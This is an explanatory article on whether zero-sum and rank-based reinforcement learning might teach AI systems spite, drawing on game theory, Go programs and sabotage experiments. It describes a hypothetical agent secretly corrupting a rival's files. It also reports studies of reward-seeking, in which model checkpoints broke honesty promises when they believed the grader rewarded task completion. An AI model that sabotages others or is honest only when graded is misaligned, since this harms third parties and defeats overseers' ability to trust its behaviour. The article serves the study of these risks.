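# Does zero-sum and rank-based training teach AI systems to harm opponents?

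## Zero-sum training and what a drive to harm would be

Zero-sum training makes AI systems compete so that one system's gain is always another's loss. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Programs trained this way have developed strategies beyond human expertise in go, chess and poker, and developers now use the same method on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Such a system is rewarded only when an opponent does badly. It may learn only how to win the game it is trained on, or it may also learn a wider tendency to leave others worse off.

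### How the training works

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the learner, called an agent, interacts with its surroundings. At each step the agent observes something of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the agent observes. In present systems the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters. After some play, the training algorithm shifts those parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. The training objective is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of rewards over time, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The update uses only actions and rewards, not the agent's reasons for acting,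 if it has any.

A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, where a payoff is a number measuring how good the outcome is for one player. In a poker game among friends, for example, the total winnings equal the total losses. If two people divide a cake, the payoffs add up to one cake instead of zero, but one person's gain is still the other's loss, and the same theory covers both cases. Most dealings between people are different. In the survey's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners serve 2 years each if both lie, 7 each if both confess, and 1 and 8 if only one confesses. The totals are 4, 14 and 9 years, so the prisoners, unlike the poker players, can do well or badly together.

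A rank-based reward depends on how an agent's score compares with its competitors' scores. If a school gives its top grade to the best three pupils in each class, a pupil can move up by studying or because a classmate has a bad day. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, shows how ranking affects incentives in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. A player in a tournament might occasionally get the chance to make an opponent lose 100 points, with no loss to itself and without the opponent finding out. The player has no reason to do this if prizes depend on its own points, but if they depend on rank, it has a reason every time and would even give up a little of its own score for the chance.

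In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. IBM researchers used the idea in 1992 for the backgammon program TD-Gammon. A known weakness of self-play is that agents can cycle through strategies without improving. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. To address this, DeepMind used league training, which maintains a population of opponents. The main agents try to beat everyone, while "exploiter" agents try to expose the main agents' flaws. DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player train by probing particular weaknesses. The resulting program ranked above 99.8% of active players.

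The method has since moved from board games to text. *SPIRAL* (2025) had language models play zero-sum games against improving versions of themselves and reported gains of up to 10% across eight reasoning benchmarks. *GameSmith* (2026) expanded the set of games to 336 machine-verified variants. One small model's average over 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 when it imitated a larger model's self-play on these games, and to 64.9 after its own self-play. In these results, reasoning skill learned in competition carries over to tasks that have no opponent. Benchmark scores of this sort can't show whether a disposition towards other parties carries over too.

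### Harm as a means and harm as an end

A system has a drive to harm only if the other party's loss is a goal in itself. A chess program that captures a queen makes its opponent worse off, but nobody would call it cruel, because the capture is a means of winning.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences. They distinguish three kinds of spite. Generalized spite is directed at other agents in general, vengefulness at those the agent perceives to have wronged it or broken a norm, and group-specific spite at members of a particular group. They write that vengefulness is very common in people, while generalized spite is rare.

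The most important word in that definition is "intrinsic", because it excludes harm done as a means to something else. An agent that punishes a cheat to deter the next one has no reason to continue if it is convinced that nobody will ever hear of the punishment, whereas a vengeful agent would continue anyway.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern of computation that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to some result X. This definition is a tool for predicting behaviour and does not imply that the network contains anything like a human wish. Under it, harm is an end for an agent if the agent favours actions that it predicts will make the other party lose, even when nothing else depends on that loss.

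Suppose an agent's utility is its own payoff minus β times the other party's payoff. If β is zero, the agent ignores the other party's payoff. If β is positive, the agent will accept some loss to make the other party lose more. A positive β is called the agent's spite weight, and it measures how strong the drive to harm is.

Economists test for the same thing in people with a laboratory game called Joy of Destruction. In one example from *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a participant may pay $2 to take $4 away from somebody else and gains nothing in the game by doing so. *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* reports a one-shot version with 172 people, 10.46% of whom destroyed an anonymous partner's money at their own expense. Language models learn from human writing, so they could have some willingness to destroy before any competitive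 training starts. Only a comparison with the same model before that training would show what the training added.

### Five things an agent might have learned

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, were trained by writing programs for the same tasks, where the one that did better received +1 and the other received −1. Now that training has ended, A does routine maintenance on a company server that also holds B's unfinished project. A could corrupt B's files. Nobody has asked it to, nobody would trace the damage, and A's own work would be unaffected.

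A *harm drive* is generalized spite learned in training, a tendency to lower others' payoffs that persists outside the competition even when it gains the system nothing. If competition has given A a harm drive, A corrupts B's files, even if doing so slightly lowers its own payoff. It would be about as likely to corrupt a stranger's project. If A damaged only B's files, that would look more like a grudge against B.

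*Rank-seeking*, a motive to be ahead of others, would lead to different behaviour. The server has no ranking, so A leaves the files alone, but if a public leaderboard showed B one place above A, A would corrupt them. Psychologists have long tried to separate this motive from plain self-interest in people, mainly with questionnaires about dividing points, but it is hard to do. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors*, compared two such questionnaires using choices by 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions. One offers options such as 480 points for oneself and 480 for another person, 540 and 280, or 480 and 80. The self-interested choice is 540 and 280. Someone who picks 480 and 80 gives up 60 points to widen the lead from 260 to 400, which requires a β greater than 0.3 in the formula above. But that person may want either to be further ahead or to see the other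 person do badly, and the choice fits both motives equally well. Liu and colleagues also found that when a single option served both self-interest and competition, competitive people tended to choose as self-interested people did. Certain language models also chose competitively in the point-allocation games of *neuralFOMO* (2025), systematically picking whatever maximized their relative advantage while defending their choices in ethical terms.

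*Self-interest* means maximizing one's own payoff and giving no weight to anyone else's. In this scene, damage takes no effort and carries no risk, so a self-interested A has no reason either to touch B's files or to spare them, and could do either. If damage took even slight effort or risk, A would leave the files alone. Damage is therefore much better evidence of a harm drive when the agent gives something up to cause it. A self-interested A would still delete B's project if it needed the disk space.

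The fourth candidate is *reward-seeking*, in which A does whatever it expects its training signal or grader to score highly. A corrupts the files if it believes the server is one more round of training in which B's failure is rewarded, but it behaves impeccably if it expects a grader to penalize vandalism. In the second case, a tester who looked only at this scene would learn little about what A does when it is sure that nobody is grading.

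There is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can lead a model to seek reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained copies on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the tendency to seek reward had grown during training. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model may seek reward as an end or as a means to something else, and may do so only in some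 contexts.

Last, A may have learned only a *game-bound strategy*, a way of winning that is triggered by features of the training game and does not appear elsewhere. *Stratagem* (2026) describes how language models trained on games can pick up rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen", which win at cards but are useless elsewhere. Sabotage could be a similar rule of thumb. If A learned to spoil B's programs whenever it saw a score counter and a rival's entry side by side, it would not sabotage anything on the server, where neither appears. If someone recreated those cues around the files, A might return to sabotage, whatever it expected a grader to think of it.

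These five are not mutually exclusive. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* allows for "kludges", combinations of motivations that are active in different contexts and together earn high reward. For example, an agent could be game-bound in card games and reward-seeking in coding tasks.

### Why the difference matters

One danger of a harm drive is that it makes an agent less averse to destruction. Suppose two agents dispute 100 units of a resource. They can split it evenly or fight, which destroys 40 units and gives the remaining 60 to the winner, and each is equally likely to win. A self-interested agent expects 50 from the split and 30 from the fight, so it loses 20 on average by fighting. For an agent with spite weight β, the split is worth 50 − 50β and the fight 30 − 30β, so the expected loss from fighting is 20(1 − β), which is 10 at β = 0.5 and zero at β =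 1. Winning also matters more to this agent, because the gap between victory and defeat grows from 60 to 60(1 + β).

Macé and colleagues make the same argument in words. Agents that bargain without knowing each other's limits must weigh a better deal against the risk of a breakdown, and spite makes a breakdown seem less bad and winning more attractive. They add that spite does not by definition raise the expected losses from conflict, because an opponent that knows it is facing a spiteful agent may give way.

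An agent that maximizes its lead over one rival has β = 1 in this arithmetic, so the fight would be no net loss to it either. Unlike a drive to harm, though, its interest in the rival's losses ends where nobody is comparing the two.

The second reason for concern is that a motive to harm might outlast the game in which it was learned, whereas a habit specific to that game can end with it. Macé and colleagues expect preferences to be more persistent than other parts of a policy, because agents generally act to preserve their preferences. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering, therefore cares which kind of failure occurs. In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the group says it would prefer an AI system with the wrong goals to be indifferent to people rather than malicious, because a powerful system with a drive to harm could bring about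 something worse than the loss of everything valuable.

Researchers still dispute how likely any of this is. Macé and colleagues describe four routes by which spite could arise in training. They recommend selecting agents on absolute rather than relative performance, but they are not confident that developers can shape the goals of a system whose alignment has failed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes it as plausible that competitive training selects for aggression and spite, as evolution may have done in people. But it describes as "largely unanswered" the question of whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance.

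Wins and losses in training can't show which of the five dispositions a system has learned, because in a two-player zero-sum game all five can lead to the same moves. The disagreement is over which of them training instils, and under what conditions. The variety of training environments could matter a good deal. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a patchwork of narrow habits may be enough if training offers only a few kinds of incentive, but it does worse each time the agent meets a new environment, which favours motives that work everywhere. A policy trained on three games may therefore have learned quite different things about its opponents from one trained on hundreds.

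## Why winning and hurting the opponent coincide in two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that wants to win and an agent that wants its opponent to lose make the same choices. The proof takes two lines of algebra, and it also shows what must change about the game before the two agents make different choices.

### The algebra

Let u be the agent's own payoff and v the other player's. An agent with spite weight β has the utility u − βv. In a zero-sum game v = −u, so the utility becomes

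u − β(−u) = u + βu = (1 + β)u.

When β is above −1, the factor 1 + β is positive, and multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change how the actions rank. A self-interested agent (β = 0) picks the action with the highest expected u. So do agents with β = 0.5 and β = 10, whose utilities are 1.5u and 11u. An agent that only wants v to be low also picks that action, because it maximizes −v, which equals u.

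Mild kindness likewise doesn't change how the agent plays. At β = −0.5, the agent counts the other's payoff half as much as its own, but its utility is 0.5u, so it still plays to win. This holds until β reaches −1, where both payoffs count equally and the agent is indifferent to who wins, while below −1 it tries to lose.

If the payoffs add up to a constant c instead of zero, then v = c − u and the utility is (1 + β)u − βc. The last term is the same in every outcome, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. With one cake to divide and β = 0.5, the utility is 1.5u − 0.5, and the agent takes the largest slice it can get, as would an agent that maximizes only its own share.

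In a two-player zero-sum game, choices between moves that are equally good for the agent can't reveal a drive to harm either. On the company server described earlier, agent A could damage B's files without losing anything itself, so a drive to harm would show in its behavior. A zero-sum game never offers such a choice, because two moves that are equally good for the agent are equally bad for its opponent.

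When players make mistakes, spite can have the same effect on play as greater skill. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer players' payoffs from their moves. In its model, the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power η times its expected payoff, so a player with a higher η picks the better action more reliably. For an agent with spite weight β, the exponent is η(1 + β) times the expected payoff. An agent with β = 1 and η = 2 therefore plays exactly like a self-interested agent with η = 4, and an observer could tell them apart only by learning η from some other source.

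Payoffs are hard to recover from play, even leaving spite aside. In the model that Liao and colleagues use, a game with three actions per player has nine unknown payoffs, but the players' behavior supplies only four equations, so they assume that the payoffs depend on a small number of known features. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise finds that rewards in multi-agent systems are generally not identifiable without extra assumptions. It is enough to assume that the game is zero-sum and that each reward splits into separate terms for the two players' actions. But assuming a zero-sum game fixes how v depends on u, so this approach cannot be used to find out how the agent weighs one against the other.

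### Protecting oneself and holding the other down

The best-known theorem about zero-sum games, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, also leads to this conclusion. In a football penalty kick, for example, the kicker shoots left or right, the goalkeeper dives left or right (as the kicker sees it), and both must choose at the same moment. Suppose the kicker's chances of scoring are as follows.

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
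|---|---|---|
| **Kick left** | 40% | 90% |
| **Kick right** | 80% | 30% |

The keeper's payoff is the chance that no goal results, so the two payoffs always add up to 100%.

A kicker who always shoots left may score as little as 40% of the time, and one who always shoots right as little as 30%. A kicker who picks left or right at random, with equal probability, scores 60% of the time whichever way the keeper dives. No other mixture guarantees as much, so this is the kicker's *maximin* strategy, the one that makes the worst case as good as possible.

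If the keeper dives left 60% of the time, the kicker scores 60% of the time with either shot. With any other mixture, the kicker could score more often by choosing the better shot. Diving left 60% of the time is therefore the keeper's *minimax* strategy, the one that keeps the opponent's best achievable result as low as possible.

Both calculations give 60%. Von Neumann proved that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the most one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold that player, provided both may randomize. The keeper's maximin and minimax strategies are therefore the same, so a keeper who only wants to make saves dives left 60% of the time, as does one who only wants the striker to fail.

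Outside zero-sum games, maximin and minimax strategies have different uses. *Minmax and Maxmin* (2007), a UBC lecture, recommends maximin to a conservative player, or to a paranoid one "who believes everyone is out to get him", and minimax to a player who wants "to punish the other agent as much as possible".

The equivalence also limits what an agent can learn about its opponents. *One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2019) quotes a 1944 passage in which von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern wrote that a maximin player is safe even if the opponent acts from "the desire to inflict a loss". In a zero-sum game, such an opponent plays just like one who wants to gain, so an agent that has played only zero-sum games has had no reason to tell the two apart.

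### Where the two come apart

The UBC lecture includes a trick for finding a player's maximin strategy in any two-player game. The strategy depends only on the player's own payoffs, so one can replace the opponent's payoffs with the negatives of the player's and solve the resulting zero-sum game. This treats the opponent as purely spiteful. To find a minimax strategy, one instead replaces the player's own payoffs with the negatives of the opponent's, which treats the player as purely spiteful. Both replacements leave the payoffs unchanged only in a zero-sum game, where each player's payoffs are already the negatives of the other's.

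Suppose two bakers have shops on the same street. The first can spend the morning baking or telling passers-by that the second's bread is stale. The second can open or stay closed. Each cell gives the first baker's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second baker opens | Second baker stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **First baker bakes** | 5, 5 | 6, 0 |
| **First baker smears** | 4, 0 | 5, 0 |

Baking guarantees the first baker at least 5 and smearing only 4, so the maximin strategy is to bake. But if the first baker bakes, the second can earn 5 by opening. Smearing holds the second baker to 0 whatever happens, so the minimax strategy is to smear. Because self-protection and punishment require opposite actions here, the first baker's choice gives some evidence of the baker's motive.

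With the second shop open, the first baker can bake (5 for me, 5 for you) or smear (4 for me, 0 for you). A purely self-interested baker bakes, since 5 is more than 4. For a baker with spite weight β, baking is worth 5 − 5β and smearing is worth 4 − 0β = 4. These are equal at β = 0.2, and a baker with a higher β smears. For example, baking is worth 4.5 to a baker with β = 0.1, who still bakes, but only 2.5 to one with β = 0.5, who smears.

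The threshold is the agent's own loss divided by the loss it causes its opponent. The first baker gives up 1 to make the neighbour lose 5, so the threshold is 0.2. A zero-sum game can't contain such a trade-off. If the options were (5, −5) and (4, −4), the first would be both best for the agent and worst for its opponent, and the agent would choose it at any β above −1.

Like the competitive answers in the point-allocation questionnaires, a smear is equally consistent with rank-seeking and a drive to harm. But this single choice distinguishes both motives from self-interest, which no number of zero-sum games could do.

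An agent might also learn a false belief from zero-sum games, rather than a bad motive. Ismail argues that maximin misleads in ordinary games because it guards against opponents who would have to hurt themselves to hurt you. In one of Ismail's games, one pair of actions gives both players 100, but the second player could switch to an action that leaves both with 0. Because such switches are possible, none of the first player's actions guarantees more than 0, and maximin gives no guidance. Yet the second player's only profitable switch gives that player 105 and still leaves the first player with 100. Ismail therefore proposes a criterion that assumes players "do not harm themselves for the sake of harming others", and it recommends the pair of actions worth 100 each.

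A policy trained only against opponents whose gain was its loss might act as if this were true of everyone, refusing good deals or attacking first. Its behavior could look hostile even though it placed no value on anyone's loss. A tester can check for this by offering choices like the bakers' with the second shop already open, where the other party has no remaining move that could hurt the policy.

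### Winning, and winning by more

Many games have a score as well as a winner, and a developer must decide which to reward. In go, the player with more points at the end wins, by anything from half a point to the whole board. A developer can reward the agent by its margin of victory, or give it +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Both rewards are zero-sum, so the algebra above applies to both, but once a win is certain, only the margin reward increases as the agent takes more points from its opponent.

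Under a margin reward, each point taken from the opponent adds the same amount to the reward, up to the final move. If the reward depends only on winning, damaging the opponent helps only while it makes a win more likely. Once the win is safe, further damage adds nothing, and it lowers the expected reward if it puts the win at any risk. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes how programs that maximize their chance of winning, including DeepMind's AlphaGo, choose inferior moves when they are ahead and often win by a small margin.

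Suppose a program can choose between two plans. The safe plan wins by half a point nine times in ten and otherwise loses by half a point. The bold plan wins by 40 points one time in five and otherwise loses by 5. The bold plan has an average margin of +4, against +0.4 for the safe one, so a program that maximizes its average margin chooses the bold plan and loses four games out of five.

Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tested the margin reward in *Leela Zero Score*. They took an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, had it predict score differences instead of wins on a small 9×9 board, and trained it on 1.4 million games against itself. They also removed a rule that let the program stop once passing would win the game, because an agent that maximizes its score should keep playing while it can still gain points. The finished program lost 14 of 15 games to a co-author who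 was a strong amateur. Several times, in balanced positions, it attacked recklessly to increase its lead instead of settling for a narrow victory, and lost as a result.

The program's reward was its margin, and an agent indifferent to its opponent would pursue that margin just as hard, so this vicious-looking play is not evidence of spite. The aggression also didn't make the program a strong player. It won only 48% of its games against a mid-level version of SAI, which learns from wins and losses.

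A developer can also reward both winning and the score. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes the Go program KataGo, which adds a bonus for the score to its reward for winning. In the paper's example, the bonus stays between −0.5 and +0.5, while the difference between winning and losing is worth 2. The bonus changes little at scores far from the one the program expects, so an unlikely rout adds little reward when the program is already likely to win.

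When an agent is trained only to win, its play after the win is certain can give some evidence of whether it also aims to harm its opponent, because its reward is then the same whatever it does. An agent whose goal is to make its opponent lose points would keep taking them, while an agent whose only goal is to win would have no reason to take them or leave them. This evidence is weak because a bigger lead is usually safer while the game is undecided, so an agent could keep taking points out of habit after they stop mattering.

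### Games that are zero-sum after rescaling

Winning and harming the opponent can coincide even when the payoffs don't add up to a constant. In *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, Demski gives the example of matching pennies, in which Alice and Bob each name heads or tails at the same time. Alice wins if they match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose a win is worth 100 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and a loss is worth 0 to either. The total is then either 100 or 1, but the players' interests are just as opposed. Demski argues that what matters is that the outcomes lie on a downward-sloping line in a plot of Alice's payoff against Bob's.

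Game theorists call a two-player game *strictly competitive* if, whenever the players change their strategies, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. Textbooks disagreed for decades about whether this was a wider class than zero-sum games. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) noted that nobody had published a proof either way. They gave two proofs that every strictly competitive game with finitely many actions can be turned into a zero-sum game by multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) extended the result to more general sets of strategies in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*.

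If u is a player's own payoff and v is the opponent's, then v = k − λu, with k constant and λ positive. The utility u − βv then equals (1 + βλ)u − βk, so every positive β ranks the actions as self-interest does. Kindness is easier to detect. For Bob, λ is 100, because Alice loses 100 units for each unit he gains. If he gives her payoff 2% of the weight of his own, he prefers losing, because her gain of 100 is worth 2 to him and winning is worth only 1. A developer could therefore expose slight kindness by scaling the two players' payoffs differently, but no choice of scale would expose spite.

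The definition covers randomized strategies as well as fixed ones. Adler and colleagues point out that without this condition, the class of games is wider. In a football league, for example, a win earns 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0, so whenever one team does better the other does worse. But a draw hands out 2 points in total and a decisive result hands out 3. Two teams that toss a coin for the win therefore expect 1.5 points each, more than the 1 point each would get from a draw.

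Under that scoring, spite can change a team's decisions. Suppose a team is drawing and could launch an all-out attack that will either win or lose the match. A self-interested team attacks if its chance of winning is above one in three, because a one-in-three chance of 3 points is worth, on average, the 1 point it gets from a draw. A team with β = 1 cares about the difference between the two sides' points, so it attacks only if its chance is above one in two. At a 40% chance, the self-interested team attacks and the spiteful one keeps the draw. In chess, where a win gives 1 point and a draw gives each player half a point, the threshold is one in two for every β above −1.

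A developer who wants the equivalence to hold, or to fail, therefore has to check the rewards themselves, because a contest over a fixed resource isn't necessarily zero-sum. Theft creates no property, as Demski notes, but it can be far from zero-sum because the thief and the victim may value the property very differently.

### What the reward leaves undecided

A zero-sum reward rewards two agents equally if they play equally well, whatever their spite weights β, as long as both weights are above −1. Training on such a reward therefore has no direct tendency to raise or lower β. Training can have such a tendency in other games. For example, an agent rewarded for its own payoff loses a point every time it picks (4, 0) over (5, 5), so training should gradually remove the habit.

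An agent trained on zero-sum games may still have a particular motive, and spite and self-interest need not be equally likely, even if its play can't distinguish them. Similarly, if a woman orders soup every day in a canteen where soup is always the cheapest dish, the cashier can't tell whether she likes soup or is saving money. She still has a reason, and it will affect what she orders if soup stops being the cheapest dish.

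Macé and colleagues suggest that many zero-sum games in training could create pressure towards generalized spite, because minimizing others' reward is "a direct proxy for optimal performance" in those games. The claim about the proxy follows from the algebra. But maximizing one's own payoff is an equally good proxy, so the reward alone can't determine which motive an agent learns. They consider two possibilities. Motives that form early in training may become lasting goals, so the outcome would depend on which motive the agent happens to learn first. Or the history may matter little, and the outcome may depend on the training objective and on which solutions neural networks find most readily. They don't claim to know which is right.

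The agent's starting point could matter too. A language model that had picked up a little spite or a little kindness from human writing would lose no reward by keeping it, however many zero-sum games it played.

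## Ranking rewards with many players

When a developer ranks more than two agents, an agent can win without hurting any particular rival. It can move up the ranking by lowering the score of a rival above it or by raising its own score, which helps it against every rival at once. Whether harming a rival benefits the agent overall depends mostly on the number of competitors and on how the developer rewards each place.

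### Two ways to climb

Economists studied this problem in workplaces. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) compared paying workers for each unit they produce with paying fixed prizes by rank, as a firm does when it promotes a vice-president to president. In their model, a worker's output is skill plus luck, and the worker with the higher output wins the larger prize, however narrow the margin. Workers acquire skill until the cost of a little more equals the expected gain, which is the gap between the prizes times the increase in the chance of winning. Prizes of 100 and 50 therefore give workers the same incentive as prizes of 1,050 and 1,000.

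Workers in this model can't affect each other's output. Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) considers workers who can, and concludes that narrower pay gaps reduce uncooperative behavior when pay depends on comparisons between workers. Economists call it *sabotage* when a competitor spends effort to lower a rival's output. With two competitors, the chance of winning depends only on the difference between their scores, so lowering the rival's score by a point helps as much as raising one's own by a point. A competitor that cares only about winning does whichever takes less effort for the next point.

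With more competitors, agent i wins only if its score yᵢ exceeds the highest of the other scores, so its chance of winning is P(yᵢ > max yⱼ). *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) uses this expression to explain why sabotage becomes less worthwhile as the number of competitors grows. Raising yᵢ improves the agent's chances against every rival, while sabotaging one rival improves them only against that rival.

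The reward for each place determines which rival is worth attacking. Suppose four programs are about to finish a game with 10, 7, 6 and 3 points, and each can take points from one rival.

If only first place earns a reward, the program with 7 points can win by taking more than 3 points from the leader. The program with 6 points would have to lower two rivals' scores to win, and no program gains by attacking the one with 3 points.

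Under a linear placement reward, an agent earns the same amount for each rival it beats, so its expected reward is proportional to the sum of its chances of beating each one. The program with 6 points now needs to do the least harm to gain a place, since it only has to take just over 1 point from the program with 7. When luck also affects the scores, an agent gains most by harming a rival that is likely to finish close to it. Linear rewards therefore encourage agents to sabotage rivals with scores similar to their own, wherever those rivals are in the ranking.

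If the last program is eliminated and all the others survive, the program on 3 has to push another program below itself, and the program on 6 is the nearest. The other three are safe unless they have bad luck, and they protect themselves best by keeping the weakest program from catching up. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe the same reversal in contests with a single losing prize, where contestants prefer to sabotage low-ability rivals.

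### What a rival's loss is worth

A developer can also compare scores without using places, by giving each agent its *relative payoff*, which is its own score minus the average score of the other n − 1 players:

Rᵢ = uᵢ − (sum of the other players' scores) / (n − 1).

If each of n players receives its own score minus the average of the other players' scores, the rewards always add up to zero. In the total, each player's score appears once with weight 1 and n − 1 times with weight −1/(n − 1), and these cancel. Rewarding relative scores in this way therefore makes any game zero-sum, even one in which all the players could do well together.

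The formula also gives the exact value of harming a rival. Each rival's score has weight 1/(n − 1), so this is the spite weight β that the reward places on each rival's points. Suppose an agent can pay 1 point to take 5 from one rival. Its reward changes by

−1 + 5/(n − 1),

which is positive only if n is below 6. The agent gains 4 when it has a single opponent and 0.67 in a group of four. It breaks even in a group of six and loses 0.74 in a group of twenty. The first baker in the earlier example faced the same trade and had reason to smear only at a β above 0.2, which is exactly the weight in a group of six.

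An agent that accepts a loss to harm a single rival, regardless of the group's size, earns more reward in pairs and less in large groups. Training in a large ranked group should therefore discourage this habit.

A large group doesn't offer this protection when one action harms every rival. If an agent gives up 1 point to take 5 points from each rival, it gains 4 points relative to their average, whether it has one rival or a hundred. Jamming a shared communication channel could have this effect if the agent doesn't need the channel.

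Players who take no part in an attack also benefit from it. In a group of four, suppose A gives up 1 point to make B lose 5. A's reward rises by 0.67 and B's falls by 4.67, while C's and D's rise by 2 each. C and D gain more than A because they lose no points themselves and benefit from A's loss as well as B's. Each player would therefore rather leave the attack to somebody else. Chowdhury and Gürtler call sabotage a public good for the remaining contestants and expect contestants to sabotage less as their number grows.

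If all four players attack and each hits a different victim, every player loses 6 points and every relative payoff returns to zero. The loss appears only in the raw scores. A developer who monitored just the average reward would miss it, because that average is zero in every game.

### Leaders, neighbours and allies

When only first place matters, the strongest competitor attracts the most attacks. If an agent is sure that one rival will beat all the others, attacking anyone else can't improve its chance of winning. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace this logic to Martin Shubik's 1954 analysis of three-person shooting contests. Suppose the three hit their targets 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, and each simultaneously fires one shot at the more accurate of the other two. The best shooter survives with probability 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, the second best survives with probability 20%, and the worst always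 survives because nobody aims at them.

Experiments and sports records give this prediction some support. In three-person laboratory contests that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, the leader going into the final round suffered more sabotage than the other players. Players who expected such attacks worked less in the early rounds to avoid taking the lead. At the judo world championships, penalized tactics that hinder an opponent's attack were more common among lower-ranked fighters and against higher-ranked opponents.

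How closely matched the rivals are also matters. In some British races, officials make higher-ranked horses carry extra weight to even out the field, and jockeys in those races interfere with other horses more often. In *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, Liu, Lu and colleagues find in a two-player model that sabotage can be stronger when the players are similarly productive, and that the better player doesn't necessarily suffer more of it. A leader who is too far ahead to catch may therefore face less sabotage than one who is barely ahead.

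Having more than two players also makes alliances possible. In a two-player zero-sum game, no agreement can benefit both players, since any change that helps one hurts the other. In the earlier group of four, an attacker loses 1 point and its target loses 5. If A and B attack each other, each ends with a relative payoff of −4. If they both attack C instead, each ends with +2.67. A and B both benefit from their truce even though the game is zero-sum, because C takes the losses. Competition can therefore reward an agent for sparing some of its rivals, and sometimes for helping one. In a four-person knockout contest that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, the strongest player may gain by helping the weaker player in the other semifinal, to get an easier final.

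These choices can reveal some kinds of spite that can't be seen in a two-player game. In any zero-sum game, the other players' rewards add up to the negative of the agent's own, so an agent that wants to lower that total, with no preference about who loses, still plays exactly like an agent that wants to win. But if A has a grudge against B and attacks B when a truce would earn A more, A gets less reward because of the grudge, and an observer can see it.

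### What people do in tournaments

Sabotage is hard to study in real workplaces because people hide it, so most of the detailed evidence comes from laboratories. In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009), Harbring and Irlenbusch had 336 students play 30 rounds in groups of one employer and three workers. In the main versions, workers chose how much effort to make and how much to sabotage, both of which were costly to them. Effort raised a worker's own output, and each unit of sabotage reduced the output of each of the other two workers by one unit. The employer, who earned more when total output was higher, could offer everyone the same wage or a larger prize for the worker with the highest output.

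Workers' sabotage rose by 0.041 units for each extra unit of the prize gap, about half the 0.083 that the theory predicts. When the instructions used neutral words, sabotage averaged 11.0 units in tournaments and 5.7 under equal wages, where workers who cared only about money would not have sabotaged at all.

The 5.7 units of sabotage under equal wages reduced only the employer's earnings, because the other workers' pay didn't depend on output. Workers may have resented the employer rather than wanted to do harm for its own sake. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in an earlier experiment by the same two economists, workers sabotaged more when the employer had chosen low prizes than when the rules had fixed them.

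Sabotage depended on how the instructions were worded and whether participants could communicate, as well as on the prize. Average sabotage over all pay schemes was 9.5 units with neutral wording and 7.1 when the instructions called the action "sabotage". It fell to 4.4 when the employer and workers could exchange messages, and many of those groups settled on high equal wages.

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) studied a subtler kind of harm in *Tournaments and Office Politics*. They had 160 students, in sessions of eight, prepare letters and stuff envelopes for 30 minutes. Each student earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality, and in some sessions the most productive student also won $25. Afterwards the students counted and rated one another's work, and a postal worker counted and rated it independently.

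| Pay scheme | Envelopes made per student | Quality-adjusted output, postal worker | Quality-adjusted output, other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per envelope, no bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, other students' ratings ignored | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, other students' ratings counted | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When the ratings affected the bonus, students credited each other with about two fewer adjusted envelopes than the postal worker did. They mainly undercounted the envelopes of students who had made more than they had. Output also fell, which Carpenter and colleagues attribute to students putting in less effort because they expected false reports.

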